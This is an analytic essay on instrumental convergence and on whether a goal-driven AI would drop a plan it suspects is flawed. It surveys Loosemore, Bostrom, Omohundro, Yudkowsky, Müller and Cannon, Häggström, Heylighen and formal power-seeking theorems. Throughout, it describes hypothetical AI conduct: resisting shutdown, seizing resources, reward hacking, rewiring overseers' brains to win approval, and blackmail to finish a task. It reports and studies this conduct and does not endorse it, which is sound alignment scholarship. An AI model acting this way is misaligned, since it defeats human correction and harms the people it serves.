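# Whether a Goal-Driven Agent Can Rationally Persist in a Plan It Has Reason to Think Is Flawed

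## The question and the concepts behind it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will seek many of the same means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. It often comes up in arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, usually alongside a description of an agent that pursues one goal relentlessly and doesn't stop when it learns that its plan probably rests on a mistake. People disagree about whether instrumental convergence explains why an agent would behave this way, and about whether the behavior would be rational.

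Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher then at Wells College in New York State, illustrated the disagreement with a superintelligent AI gardener whose goal is to pick some strawberries. The part of it that turns goals into plans concludes, with complete certainty, that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener can foresee that smears of charcoal will reach the kitchen. It knows a great deal about strawberries and what people do with them, and it hears the kitchen staff protest when it announces the plan. It also understands that bad programming led it to this plan, and that its makers wired it to carry out the programming whatever else it might know. It has no safe mode. The question is whether it would still use the flamethrower.

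In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore argued that no coherent intelligence would persist in a plan it had reason to think was flawed, and he made up the gardener while defending that paper against critics. If the gardener's wiring leaves it no alternative, the case is trivial, because asking whether it is being rational makes no more sense than asking the same of a falling stone. The case is more interesting if the gardener can weigh what it knows and choose, but then the answer depends largely on what the gardener wants, which Loosemore didn't specify.

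### What might be wrong with the flamethrower

If the gardener's goal is to have fresh, edible strawberries in the kitchen, then using the flamethrower is a failing plan, meaning one that is unlikely to achieve the agent's own goal. The gardener doesn't have to care about the cook to see the problem, because it expects the flamethrower to burn the strawberries.

Now take the goal to be merely "strawberries picked", where a strawberry counts as picked once it has left the plant and arrived in the kitchen. Charcoal might well pass. The plan works, and the fault lies further back, in a misstated goal: one that the agent really has but that differs from what its designers meant. From the protests the gardener can learn what the cook had in mind, but nothing in its goal gives any weight to what the cook had in mind. (Even on this reading the flamethrower would have to beat a pair of hands at something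 the goal rewards, perhaps speed. One critic pressed the point, and Loosemore admitted that he had put the example together in a hurry.)

Misstated goals are the more familiar worry. Loosemore's paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on what he calls a technical failure, in which code runs exactly as written but doesn't do what the programmers expected. In Yudkowsky's example, a neural network that learns to recognise smiling human faces might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. A powerful enough AI that used this network to measure its success could tile the galaxy with smileys.

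The philosopher David Thorstad collects several small, real examples of this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers rewarded one system for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release, so it turned the red brick on end and let it fall. A third, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests wherever keys were plentiful. These programs are very simple and arguably have no goals at all, but their failures came from what training had led them to do, not from a lack of skill.

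The gardener may also have a case of unreliable reasoning, meaning a reason to distrust the process that produced a plan without knowing which step is wrong. Loosemore lists reasons for this distrust that would apply to any advanced system. Its more abstract concepts may not refer to anything definite in the world. Its probabilities may contain errors. Limited resources force it to stop its searches early, and its conclusion can depend on exactly where it stopped. None of this shows that a given plan is bad. A student who gets one in five long divisions wrong has a reason to doubt any given answer, but that answer is still probably right.

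Loosemore's story fits all of these descriptions. In his telling, the faulty part is the mechanism that unpacks the goal into steps. If the gardener's real goal is the request as the cook would understand it, then the unpacking is bad reasoning and produces a plan that will fail. But if the unpacked version is what steers the gardener, then that version is its goal, and the plan is a mistake only from someone else's point of view. A gardener that wants edible fruit should treat the protests as evidence that the plan will fail. For one that wants "strawberries picked", they are just information about what cooks want, or an obstacle. A gardener that doubts its own reasoning can take them as a sign that it went wrong at some earlier step, though they don't show which one. So two people can agree on every event in the story and still give opposite answers to Loosemore's question.

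### Goals, plans and expected utility

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. If the gardener's final goal is edible strawberries in the kitchen, then reaching the strawberry bed and keeping its battery charged are instrumental goals. Final goals can be as odd as one likes. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines artificial agents that care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the decimals of pi.

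A plan is a set of steps that an agent chooses as a means to a goal, and the agent can drop the plan while keeping the goal. People arguing about relentless agents often conflate the two. Bostrom argues that agents will tend to protect their final goals from change, but he does not extend this to subgoals. He says an intelligent agent will "routinely want to change its subgoals in light of new information and insight."

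Philosophers who study means and ends make a similar distinction. Suppose the gardener intends to harvest strawberries and believes it can't do so without the flamethrower, but doesn't intend to use the flamethrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* gives three ways to resolve this conflict among its attitudes. The gardener can decide to use the flamethrower, give up on strawberries, or stop believing the flamethrower is necessary. Only the last option lets the gardener drop the bad plan and keep its goal.

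To compare plans whose results are uncertain, decision theorists use expected utility. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where utility measures how far the agent prefers an outcome and the weights are the probabilities that the act will lead there. Say that fresh strawberries in the kitchen are worth 10 to the gardener and anything else is worth 0, and that picking by hand succeeds nine times in ten. Picking by hand then has an expected utility of

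0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The flamethrower has perhaps one chance in a hundred of leaving anything edible, so its expected utility is 0.1, and a gardener that maximises expected utility won't use it. But suppose that charcoal also counts as "picked", and so is worth 10, and that the flamethrower clears the bed every time. Its expected utility is then 10, which is higher than that of picking by hand.

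Each flaw also affects the calculation differently. A failing plan has a low probability of producing the outcomes the agent values. If the goal is misstated, there may be nothing wrong with the probabilities, but the designers object to the utilities. Unreliable reasoning is harder to deal with because the gardener arrived at 0.9 and 0.01 using the same reasoning it has reason to doubt, so it can't simply accept the result as before.

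Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals. The theory has well-known difficulties, including infinite value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk, but most of the literature on convergent goals assumes it.

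### Drives and convergent goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential account of how a harmless goal can generate alarming instrumental ones. In a 2008 conference talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that without very careful design, a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." He argued from expected utility that if the robot values chess, a future in which it is turned off and can't play has very low utility, so it gains an instrumental goal of staying on. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, because they would improve its play.

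In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro grouped these tendencies under self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. He calls them drives, meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most adults have an instrumental goal of filing their tax returns, and nobody would call that a drive. The distinction matters here because an instrumental goal gives an agent a reason to act only as long as it expects the goal to be useful, while an urge can push it on regardless of what it believes.

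Bostrom's paper sets out two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

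This rules out one reply to the misstated goal, that a sufficiently clever gardener would realise charred strawberries are a silly thing to want. But it doesn't excuse a gardener that wants edible strawberries and burns them, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean matching means to ends, and that gardener does this badly.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

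- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around later can usually do more for its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, or goal preservation. An agent is more likely to serve its present final goals in future if it still has them then.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection. An agent gains from more efficient ways of turning what it has into what it wants.
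- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom notes that the goals on his list may not be useful to every agent. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach may gain nothing by trying to expand. The list contains goals, not plans, and he warns that the thesis doesn't make an agent's particular actions easy to predict, since a clever agent may find ways to reach these goals that nobody else has thought of.

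One of his footnotes describes an agent with the apparently modest final goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it counts them, tests them against the specification, and then tests them again, acquiring resources for further tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The agent is single-minded in the sense that one goal overrides all else, yet it keeps checking whether it has made a mistake. At least in theory, then, an agent can be devoted to a goal without being stubborn about a plan.

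### Explaining persistence and justifying it

Loosemore's question about the gardener contains two others, and answering one doesn't necessarily settle the other. One is whether instrumental convergence explains why an agent would relentlessly pursue a single goal even after learning that its plan is probably flawed.

Omohundro's chess robot is obsessive and has convergent instrumental goals, but he began by giving it a utility function that rewards only winning at chess. Its obsession might therefore come from the drives, or it might have been there from the start. Thorstad helps separate these possibilities by distinguishing two claims in Bostrom's thesis: "Goal Realization", that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit", that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The first doesn't automatically imply the second, because agents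 have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest to one of them. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The other question is whether carrying on would be rational. An agent might persist only because of a design flaw, which would explain its persistence but not justify it. Or it might persist for a very good reason unrelated to convergence, such as every alternative being worse.

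"Rational" has more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes roughly between whether an agent ought, or has reason, to have a certain attitude and whether that attitude coheres with the agent's others. An agent that wants strawberries and believes that only a flamethrower will get them is coherent if it uses one, though it may have no good reason to do so if it has abundant evidence that the belief is false. Some philosophers require more than either. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains except for any that will fall on a Tuesday, and held that this preference is irrational in itself, however well the man plans around it. Bostrom takes no position on this, since an agent with a strange preference could still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

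If the standard is the agent's own final goal and its evidence, each version of the gardener faces a different problem. The one that wants edible strawberries has to ask whether any other course would do better. The one that wants "strawberries picked" has, so far, no reason to object to its plan. The cook and the designers do, but the gardener would need a reason of its own to act on their objection. The gardener that distrusts its own reasoning has to use that same reasoning to decide whether to stop. Loosemore argued that an intelligent system in this last position would not go ahead, because of what it would have to know about itself.

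## The argument that an intelligent system would drop a plan it knows to be mistaken

Loosemore's objection has a forerunner in a 2006 dispute about an AI that fills the galaxy with smiling faces. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed in 2001 that people train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their values. The tiny smileys come from Yudkowsky's use of this proposal as his example of a technical failure.

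### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that smileys wouldn't fool it. He was blunter in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), where he called it contradictory for Yudkowsky's story to assume an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

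Yudkowsky (2006), in an email under the same heading, agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. A trivial program could too, by comparing pixels. But classifying pictures as smiles or non-smiles requires a rule, and an enormous number of rules fit any set of labelled examples. He later counted the possible rules in *Magical Categories* (2008). A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images. Each way of dividing those images into smiles and non-smiles is a possible rule, so there are 2^(2^65536) rules. If the training examples are a few smiles marked positive and some frowns, cats and boats marked negative, a rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits them just as well as one that excludes them. The pictures don't determine which rule is correct, because that depends on what the person who labelled them wanted.

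Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographs of tanks happened to be taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect cloudy days instead. Even a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same photographs. If the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days and the network had detected tanks, they would have thought that network was stupid.

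Hibbard replied on 15 June 2006 that people agree about classifications well enough to understand each other, and that nobody thinks a molecular smiley is a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn to classify as people do, provided that it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He conceded quite a lot with this condition, because intelligence leads the system to the human classification only after somebody has made agreement with humans one of its goals.

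In Hibbard's revised 2004 design, the system keeps learning what happiness is, and human agreement reinforces what it learns. Yudkowsky thought the problem would reappear, because the AI could mass-produce easily made objects that it classified as programmers saying yes. He added that even an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile might wire people's faces into permanent smiles once it had the power. Hibbard seems right that a very capable system would know the difference between smileys and people, but its goal determines how it uses that knowledge.

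### The maverick nanny

Loosemore took Hibbard's side in 2014 and extended the argument to a class of scenarios. The nanny of his title comes from a *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, who suggested that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks this is incoherent because the machine is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence might involve violently forcing people into something they don't want. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this.

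Loosemore blames a picture of the machine in which the AI stores its knowledge as explicit logical statements. A separate component holds the goals, breaks them down into subgoals and looks for the steps with the highest expected utility. He thinks that people who imagine such a machine also assume, often without noticing, that its conclusions are as rigid as those of a simple logic engine. He calls this assumption the doctrine of logical infallibility. Under this doctrine, the machine can't consider that its own reasoning went wrong, even when outside evidence suggests that a conclusion is unsound. It may still attach a probability to any conclusion, so it isn't necessarily certain about everything.

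Loosemore lists five facts that a superintelligence would know about itself and that are hard to reconcile with this doctrine. Three are the vague concepts, faulty probabilities and truncated searches already mentioned. The other two are that new information can overturn the machine's current beliefs, and that its engineers may keep revising its reasoning engine, with unexpected effects on long or abstract chains of thought. He finds it unbelievable that a coherent system could know all this and still act as the doctrine requires.

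To show that people do rely on the doctrine, Loosemore imagines the programmers confronting the nanny. They point out that its reasoning can reach conclusions that sharply contradict the evidence, and that the dopamine drip is one of them. He says the doomsday scenarios make sense only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care.

Loosemore also thinks Omohundro's whole analysis of AI drives is moot. Omohundro's agents pursue efficiency and resources like sociopaths, and Loosemore says they could be so single-minded only if they obeyed the doctrine, which he considers contradictory. He predicts that a machine built on the doctrine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as what he calls a swarm relaxation intelligence. In such a system, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, and no single goal statement steers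 the whole. Loosemore says human beings are already intelligences of this kind. He also expects the machine to give a secure place to the code that compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended.

### The premises

Loosemore doesn't set out his argument in numbered steps, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. An intelligent system knows that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. It has strong evidence that this particular plan results from an error.
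3. To carry out the plan despite that evidence, it would have to treat its reasoning as infallible.
4. A coherent system can't treat its reasoning as infallible while knowing that it isn't.
5. So a coherent, intelligent system won't carry out the plan.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The third is the weakest, because people often act on plans they know may be wrong. A doctor might prescribe an antibiotic before the laboratory results come back, even though she thinks there is a 40% chance it's the wrong one, because waiting would be more dangerous.

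Loosemore later told critics that the belief he had in mind is implicit. A machine wired to follow its planner acts as though it believed the planner was always right. But the doctor's behavior would look the same if she were completely certain. An action can come from certainty, from a gamble, or from not caring about the objection, and you can't tell which by watching.

A more modest premise, which doesn't mention infallibility, would be that a rational agent drops a plan when it expects an available alternative to serve its own goal better. How much of Loosemore's conclusion follows from this premise depends on what is wrong with the plan.

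Suppose the nanny wants people to be happy in the sense that people mean. The drip is then a failing plan, and the protests are excellent evidence of this. The nanny could also easily ask people what they would prefer. Loosemore is right about this nanny, which would be pursuing its own goal badly if it continued with the drip.

His argument also works fairly well for unreliable reasoning, but the five facts aren't enough to support it on their own. They apply to every conclusion the machine reaches, including the conclusion that it ought to stop, so they give it no reason to prefer one plan over another. The protests do give it a reason, because they concern this plan in particular. Wiring up the whole human population is also drastic and hard to undo, while checking the reasoning again might take an afternoon. An agent that cares about its goal has a good reason to check its reasoning when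 there is specific evidence of an error and an easy way to investigate it.

When the goal is misstated, "error" in the second premise changes meaning. In the speech Loosemore writes for the programmers, they begin with errors that make the nanny's conclusions conflict with the evidence, then offer as "a perfect example" a different kind, a design error that makes its behavior conflict with their intentions. If the nanny's final goal is a certain level of dopamine in human brains, it can agree that its programmers made an error, that they regret it, and that nobody wants the drip. It still hasn't discovered a false belief of its own or a step that won't work. To count the programmers' error as a reason to stop, it would need some standard such as "do what the programmers intended", and Loosemore doesn't show that being intelligent would give it one.

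Designers could try to supply it, and the checking code is an attempt to do so. Yudkowsky himself thought such code was an extremely good idea, but he worried that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore found this odd. If the AI has to ask before it acts, why didn't it ask before rewiring anybody's brain? That's a fair reply if the check is a constraint on every action. Yudkowsky was describing something else, a quantity for the AI to maximise, and rewiring would score very well on that. The nanny could be equally clever in both cases. (A later section looks at agents whose designers make them uncertain about their own objective.)

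Loosemore's two further conclusions have the same gap. An agent can put one goal above everything else while doubting every method it has for reaching that goal. For example, Omohundro's chess robot needs a utility function that rewards only chess, but it doesn't need to believe that it is infallible.

Loosemore predicts that the machine would redesign itself, repairing its planner and also dissolving its explicit goal into a mass of contextual constraints. Instrumental convergence is part of why the first change is plausible. Better reasoning helps with almost any goal, so a machine that found its planner never reconsidered anything would have a motive to repair it. The second change is less plausible because goal preservation is also a convergent instrumental goal. A nanny with a misstated goal could foresee that dissolving the goal would lead to fewer dopamine drips, so it would have a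 reason to improve its planner and leave the goal alone.

### A genie that understands and doesn't care

Loosemore had made a version of his argument before 2014, and his critics had already answered it with a fable. Someone summons a superintelligent genie, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The genie didn't care what the wisher meant, although it understood the wish exactly, was powerful enough to grant it, and bore the wisher no malice.

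Part of this reply is that programmers have to write the first version of a system's goals before the system can understand what they mean. They might add an instruction to adopt better values once it is clever enough to find them. But they would have to specify what counts as better, and a mistake there would carry through to the finished system. A superintelligence could explain how to write the instruction properly, but they have to write it before one exists.

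Another reply compares the machine with humans. We can infer that natural selection favored our desires because they tended to produce descendants, yet many of us use contraception without feeling that we've made a mistake. The comparison is imperfect, since natural selection, unlike a machine's designers, has no intentions and can't object to what we do. But it does show that learning where a desire came from needn't give anyone a reason to abandon it.

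A critic with experience in numerical optimisation cited George Dantzig, a mathematician who tried to compute an ideal weight-loss diet. The resulting diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, which was absurd but perfectly solved the problem as Dantzig had written it down. His wife could laugh it off, but the critic worried about computers that act before anyone has time to notice such a mistake.

Loosemore answered that he objected to the idea of a machine that knows it is rigid, foresees what its plan will do, and can see that the result clashes with everything else it knows about the subject. He was not objecting to rigid goals themselves. His example was the gardener with the flamethrower. This answer helps if the machine itself wants edible strawberries, but not if the result clashes only with what other people wanted.

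Loosemore also complained that his critics were changing the terms of the scenarios, which begin with engineers who have done their best to make the system friendly and have failed anyway. If an obvious design change would prevent the failure, we should assume the engineers made it. He thought one such change was to let the machine draw on a huge number of contextual constraints whenever it evaluates a plan. The critics replied that the individual scenarios were only illustrations, and that engineers who do their best can still overlook something. The machine might also weigh its constraints badly. And if Loosemore calls every bad outcome too dumb for a superintelligence, he makes his claim true by definition.

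His complaint is a reasonable response to anyone who says that disaster is inevitable however carefully people build the machine. But it makes safety depend on good engineering, whereas Loosemore claimed in the 2014 paper that even the worst-designed system of this type would never become a maverick nanny, because it would see the problem and fix itself.

I find one of his other rejoinders harder to dismiss.

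A machine that can't see that making people happy involves giving them some say in the matter would presumably make equally serious mistakes elsewhere, including when people tried to unplug it. This argument is reasonable for a machine that uses the same concepts to understand people and to steer its own behavior. But if a separate piece of code defines the goal, an oddity in that code needn't affect anything else. So the two sides disagree partly about what kind of machine they are discussing.

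### Two senses of intelligence

Loosemore says he doesn't need to mention human values or morality, because the contradiction he sees is purely logical. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon do bring in values. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at matching means to ends. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, so Müller and Cannon conclude that the two claims don't combine into a sound argument.

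Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. In the usual story, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. To reach the first two conclusions, the program must already have considered what is relevant outside the game. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that it would then stop short of questioning its own goal.

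Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, thinks there is a reason for the line. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that the program can consider whether other things matter more. But to answer, it needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another, and until it changes its goal, that criterion is the goal itself. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to take up ecosystem preservation will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal. Similarly, if "better" means "more games won", a Go program that rejects the claim that promises are worth keeping for their own sake has avoided a false belief. Häggström compares this to an intelligent agent not believing that the moon is made of green cheese.

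Häggström admits one large exception. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover, and knowing them might compel the agent to act on them. He is skeptical, but says that most of his reasoning would collapse if all of this were true. He also concedes that his defense is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips.

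Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when the goals conflict. An agent with several final goals can do this without any objective morality by judging one goal in light of the others, but an agent with only one final goal has no other to judge it by. Häggström's reply therefore looks convincing for the paperclip maximiser, though it applies less well to agents whose values are as mixed as ours. It also leaves open whether anything could have both a single fixed goal and a broad, flexible intelligence.

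### Goals learned from human text

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that intelligence is incompatible with persisting in a plan known to be mistaken. He cites both Hibbard and Loosemore, but his main argument is about computation. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a game of chess has roughly 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000. No physical computer could examine them all, so an intelligent agent has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks it needs values to pick out what is relevant. Evolution gave animals many such values, including fear, hunger and disgust, which compete and keep each other in check.

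A single rigid goal offers much less guidance. An agent that decides to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips might replace wooden parts with metal ones because of termites, but then it has to worry about rust. If it uses concrete instead, it has to deal with concrete rot, as well as hurricanes, burrowing rodents and software bugs.

Heylighen argues that large language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing, which mixes facts and values. He says that a model's design for a system that maximises paperclip production would cover machinery and materials, and he puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero. He therefore says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

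Heylighen's numbers rule out an agent that finds the best plan by checking every possibility, but not an agent with one goal and good shortcuts. AlphaZero, whose only goal is to win, plays chess at a superhuman level while examining far fewer than 10^88 sequences. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts tend to depend on the particular problem. A general-purpose agent would need more general ones, and human text is an obvious place to find them. But the agent could learn from the text what is relevant and get its goal from somewhere else, such as a reward its developers chose. It can learn from people that termites matter to wooden buildings without coming to share those people's values.

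Even so, language models have changed the dispute. In the fable of the genie, the programmers write the goal before the system understands anything. Developers of language models roughly reverse this order. The model first learns human concepts from text, including a great deal about happiness, and the developers then shape its behavior with human feedback or written principles. Hibbard's 2004 design, which rewards human agreement, is closer to this approach than his 2001 proposal was. He and Loosemore were largely right that a capable system would understand what people mean, although many of their opponents say they never denied it. Some readers now object that the fable assumes a hand-coded utility function. For a system that learns its values, the fable shows at most that the system might not care what people mean.

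Heylighen accepts that reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its reward, happens, and he warns that forcing a model to maximise a single number would encourage more of it. Language models also sometimes knowingly depart from their instructions, which the section on long tasks covers.

Heylighen himself describes a case in which learned values might not be enough. A user is about to lose their job, and an AI trying to help digs up incriminating evidence about the user's boss to use as blackmail. He expects guardrails, meaning training to refuse unethical requests and methods, to prevent such obvious misconduct. The plan may be a sound way to save the job, in which case checking its reasoning won't give the AI a reason to drop it. Its training data includes many texts that condemn blackmail, and whether it stops depends on how much weight its training gave to that condemnation.

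## What the theorems on instrumental convergence say about single-minded pursuit

Bostrom and Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence informally, by describing what agents with various goals would find useful. Other researchers have since proved versions of it. They had to define "most goals" and "useful" exactly and state everything they assumed about the agent, so we can check whether single-mindedness is a conclusion of the proofs or one of their assumptions.

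### Why most reward functions favour open options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent receives each time it visits that state, and later rewards usually count for less. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

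Their main example is a tiny world in which the agent first goes left, goes right or shuts down, and can't reverse that choice. Shutdown is a single state that the agent never leaves. Beyond its entrance, the region on the right has two states where the agent can settle. The region on the left has one such state and another that the agent can return to but can't stay in.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has shut down gets the reward of that one state, which averages 1/2. An agent in the region on the right can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

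"Most reward functions" here refers to the ways a given reward function's numbers can be rearranged among the states. In an example from Thorstad, shutdown is worth 3, the two states on the left are worth 2 each, the two on the right are worth 1 each, and everything else is worth nothing. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes it go right instead. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any starting numbers, at least as many rearrangements favour going right as going left, and at least as many favour going left as shutting down. The region on the right has more places where a high number can land.

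The proof requires a world in which one region contains a relabelled copy of another, and an agent that acts optimally. Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the optimality requirement and required only that a decision-maker be retargetable, meaning that a change in some parameter, such as its goal, can switch its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Even an arbitrary rule can qualify, such as reading a number from 1 to 6 and choosing A only if the number is 1. A rule that always chooses A, whatever the parameter, doesn't qualify, and they call it "stubborn". The theorem therefore doesn't cover a decision-maker whose choice nothing can change, although Turner and Tadepalli were considering changes in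 goals rather than evidence about plans.

### A junction and a bad road

A simple example, not taken from these papers, connects the result to flawed plans. An agent can take one road to outcome A or another to a junction that leads to B or C. If we draw the values of A, B and C independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the road to the junction is better in 2/3 of draws. We can therefore guess which road the agent will take without knowing what it wants, which is a simple case of instrumental convergence.

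Now suppose the agent learns that the road to the junction fails with probability q, and that failure is worth 0. If M is the larger of B and C, this road has an expected utility of (1 − q)M, and the agent does better to leave it for A whenever A is higher than that. The chance that A falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, and M averages 2/3. So A is better in

1 − (2/3)(1 − q)

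of draws. With a perfect road this is one third. It rises to one half when q is 1/4 and to two thirds when q is 1/2. The averaging that favoured the junction stops favouring it once the agent knows that the road is bad enough.

This assumes that A is still available and that the agent loses nothing by turning round. It also concerns an average over agents, while any actual agent has particular values. If A is worth 0.6 to it and the better of B and C is worth 0.8, it should switch once q exceeds 1/4. If A is worth only 0.1, it should stay on the road until q reaches 7/8. This second agent could reasonably persist with a plan that will probably fail, but because A is worth so little to it, not because the junction has more branches.

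### Choices between decision trees

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses decision trees so that his result doesn't depend on the details of reinforcement learning. The trees have forks where the agent chooses, forks where chance determines the branch, and outcomes at the tips. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a probability distribution. He assumes very little about this distribution. It doesn't favour any outcome in advance or rule out any pattern of values, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

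A convergent instrumental goal is a way of ranking the subtrees an agent could enter. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent, offered two subtrees, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can reach within a subtree. If one subtree offers every lottery that another does and more, preferring it is strictly convergent, though a given agent may not prefer it because the extra lotteries might be useless to that agent. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, as more money or energy might allow, an agent with any preferences at all can use some of the extra lotteries, so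 the preference is absolutely convergent. Such an agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain the more powerful position.

Instrumental convergence can explain why an agent takes risks for power, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to continue once the risk has become too large. At each choice, Tarsney's agent compares only what lies ahead, without regard to "her own past choices", so it gives no weight to effort already spent on a bad plan. Tarsney assumes this about his agents, so it isn't evidence about how real machines behave, but it does mean that his theorems can't explain any attachment to an old plan.

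He also proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of options and still predict what random agents will do. Imagine four possible outcomes. In one subtree, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, can get an expected utility of 1 in the first subtree but only 5/6 in the second. For an agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, the figures are 1/3 and 1/2. The two agents want different kinds of power, so we can't say which subtree a random agent would enter without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

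### Biases rather than guarantees

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gets weaker results from a similar starting point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random. He finds that instrumental rationality biases her towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires (discussed in a later section), and choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation or acquiring resources.

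A draft of Gallow's paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, explains the first bias. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many different worlds is an average over all of them, so it tends to be middling. An act with a definite result is more likely to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, and so more likely to have the highest expected utility. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, her chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also shows that if Sia can care about which act she performs as well as about its results, then in any choice among three acts she has at least a one in four chance of picking each.

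Gallow repeatedly warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". People who have to name a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

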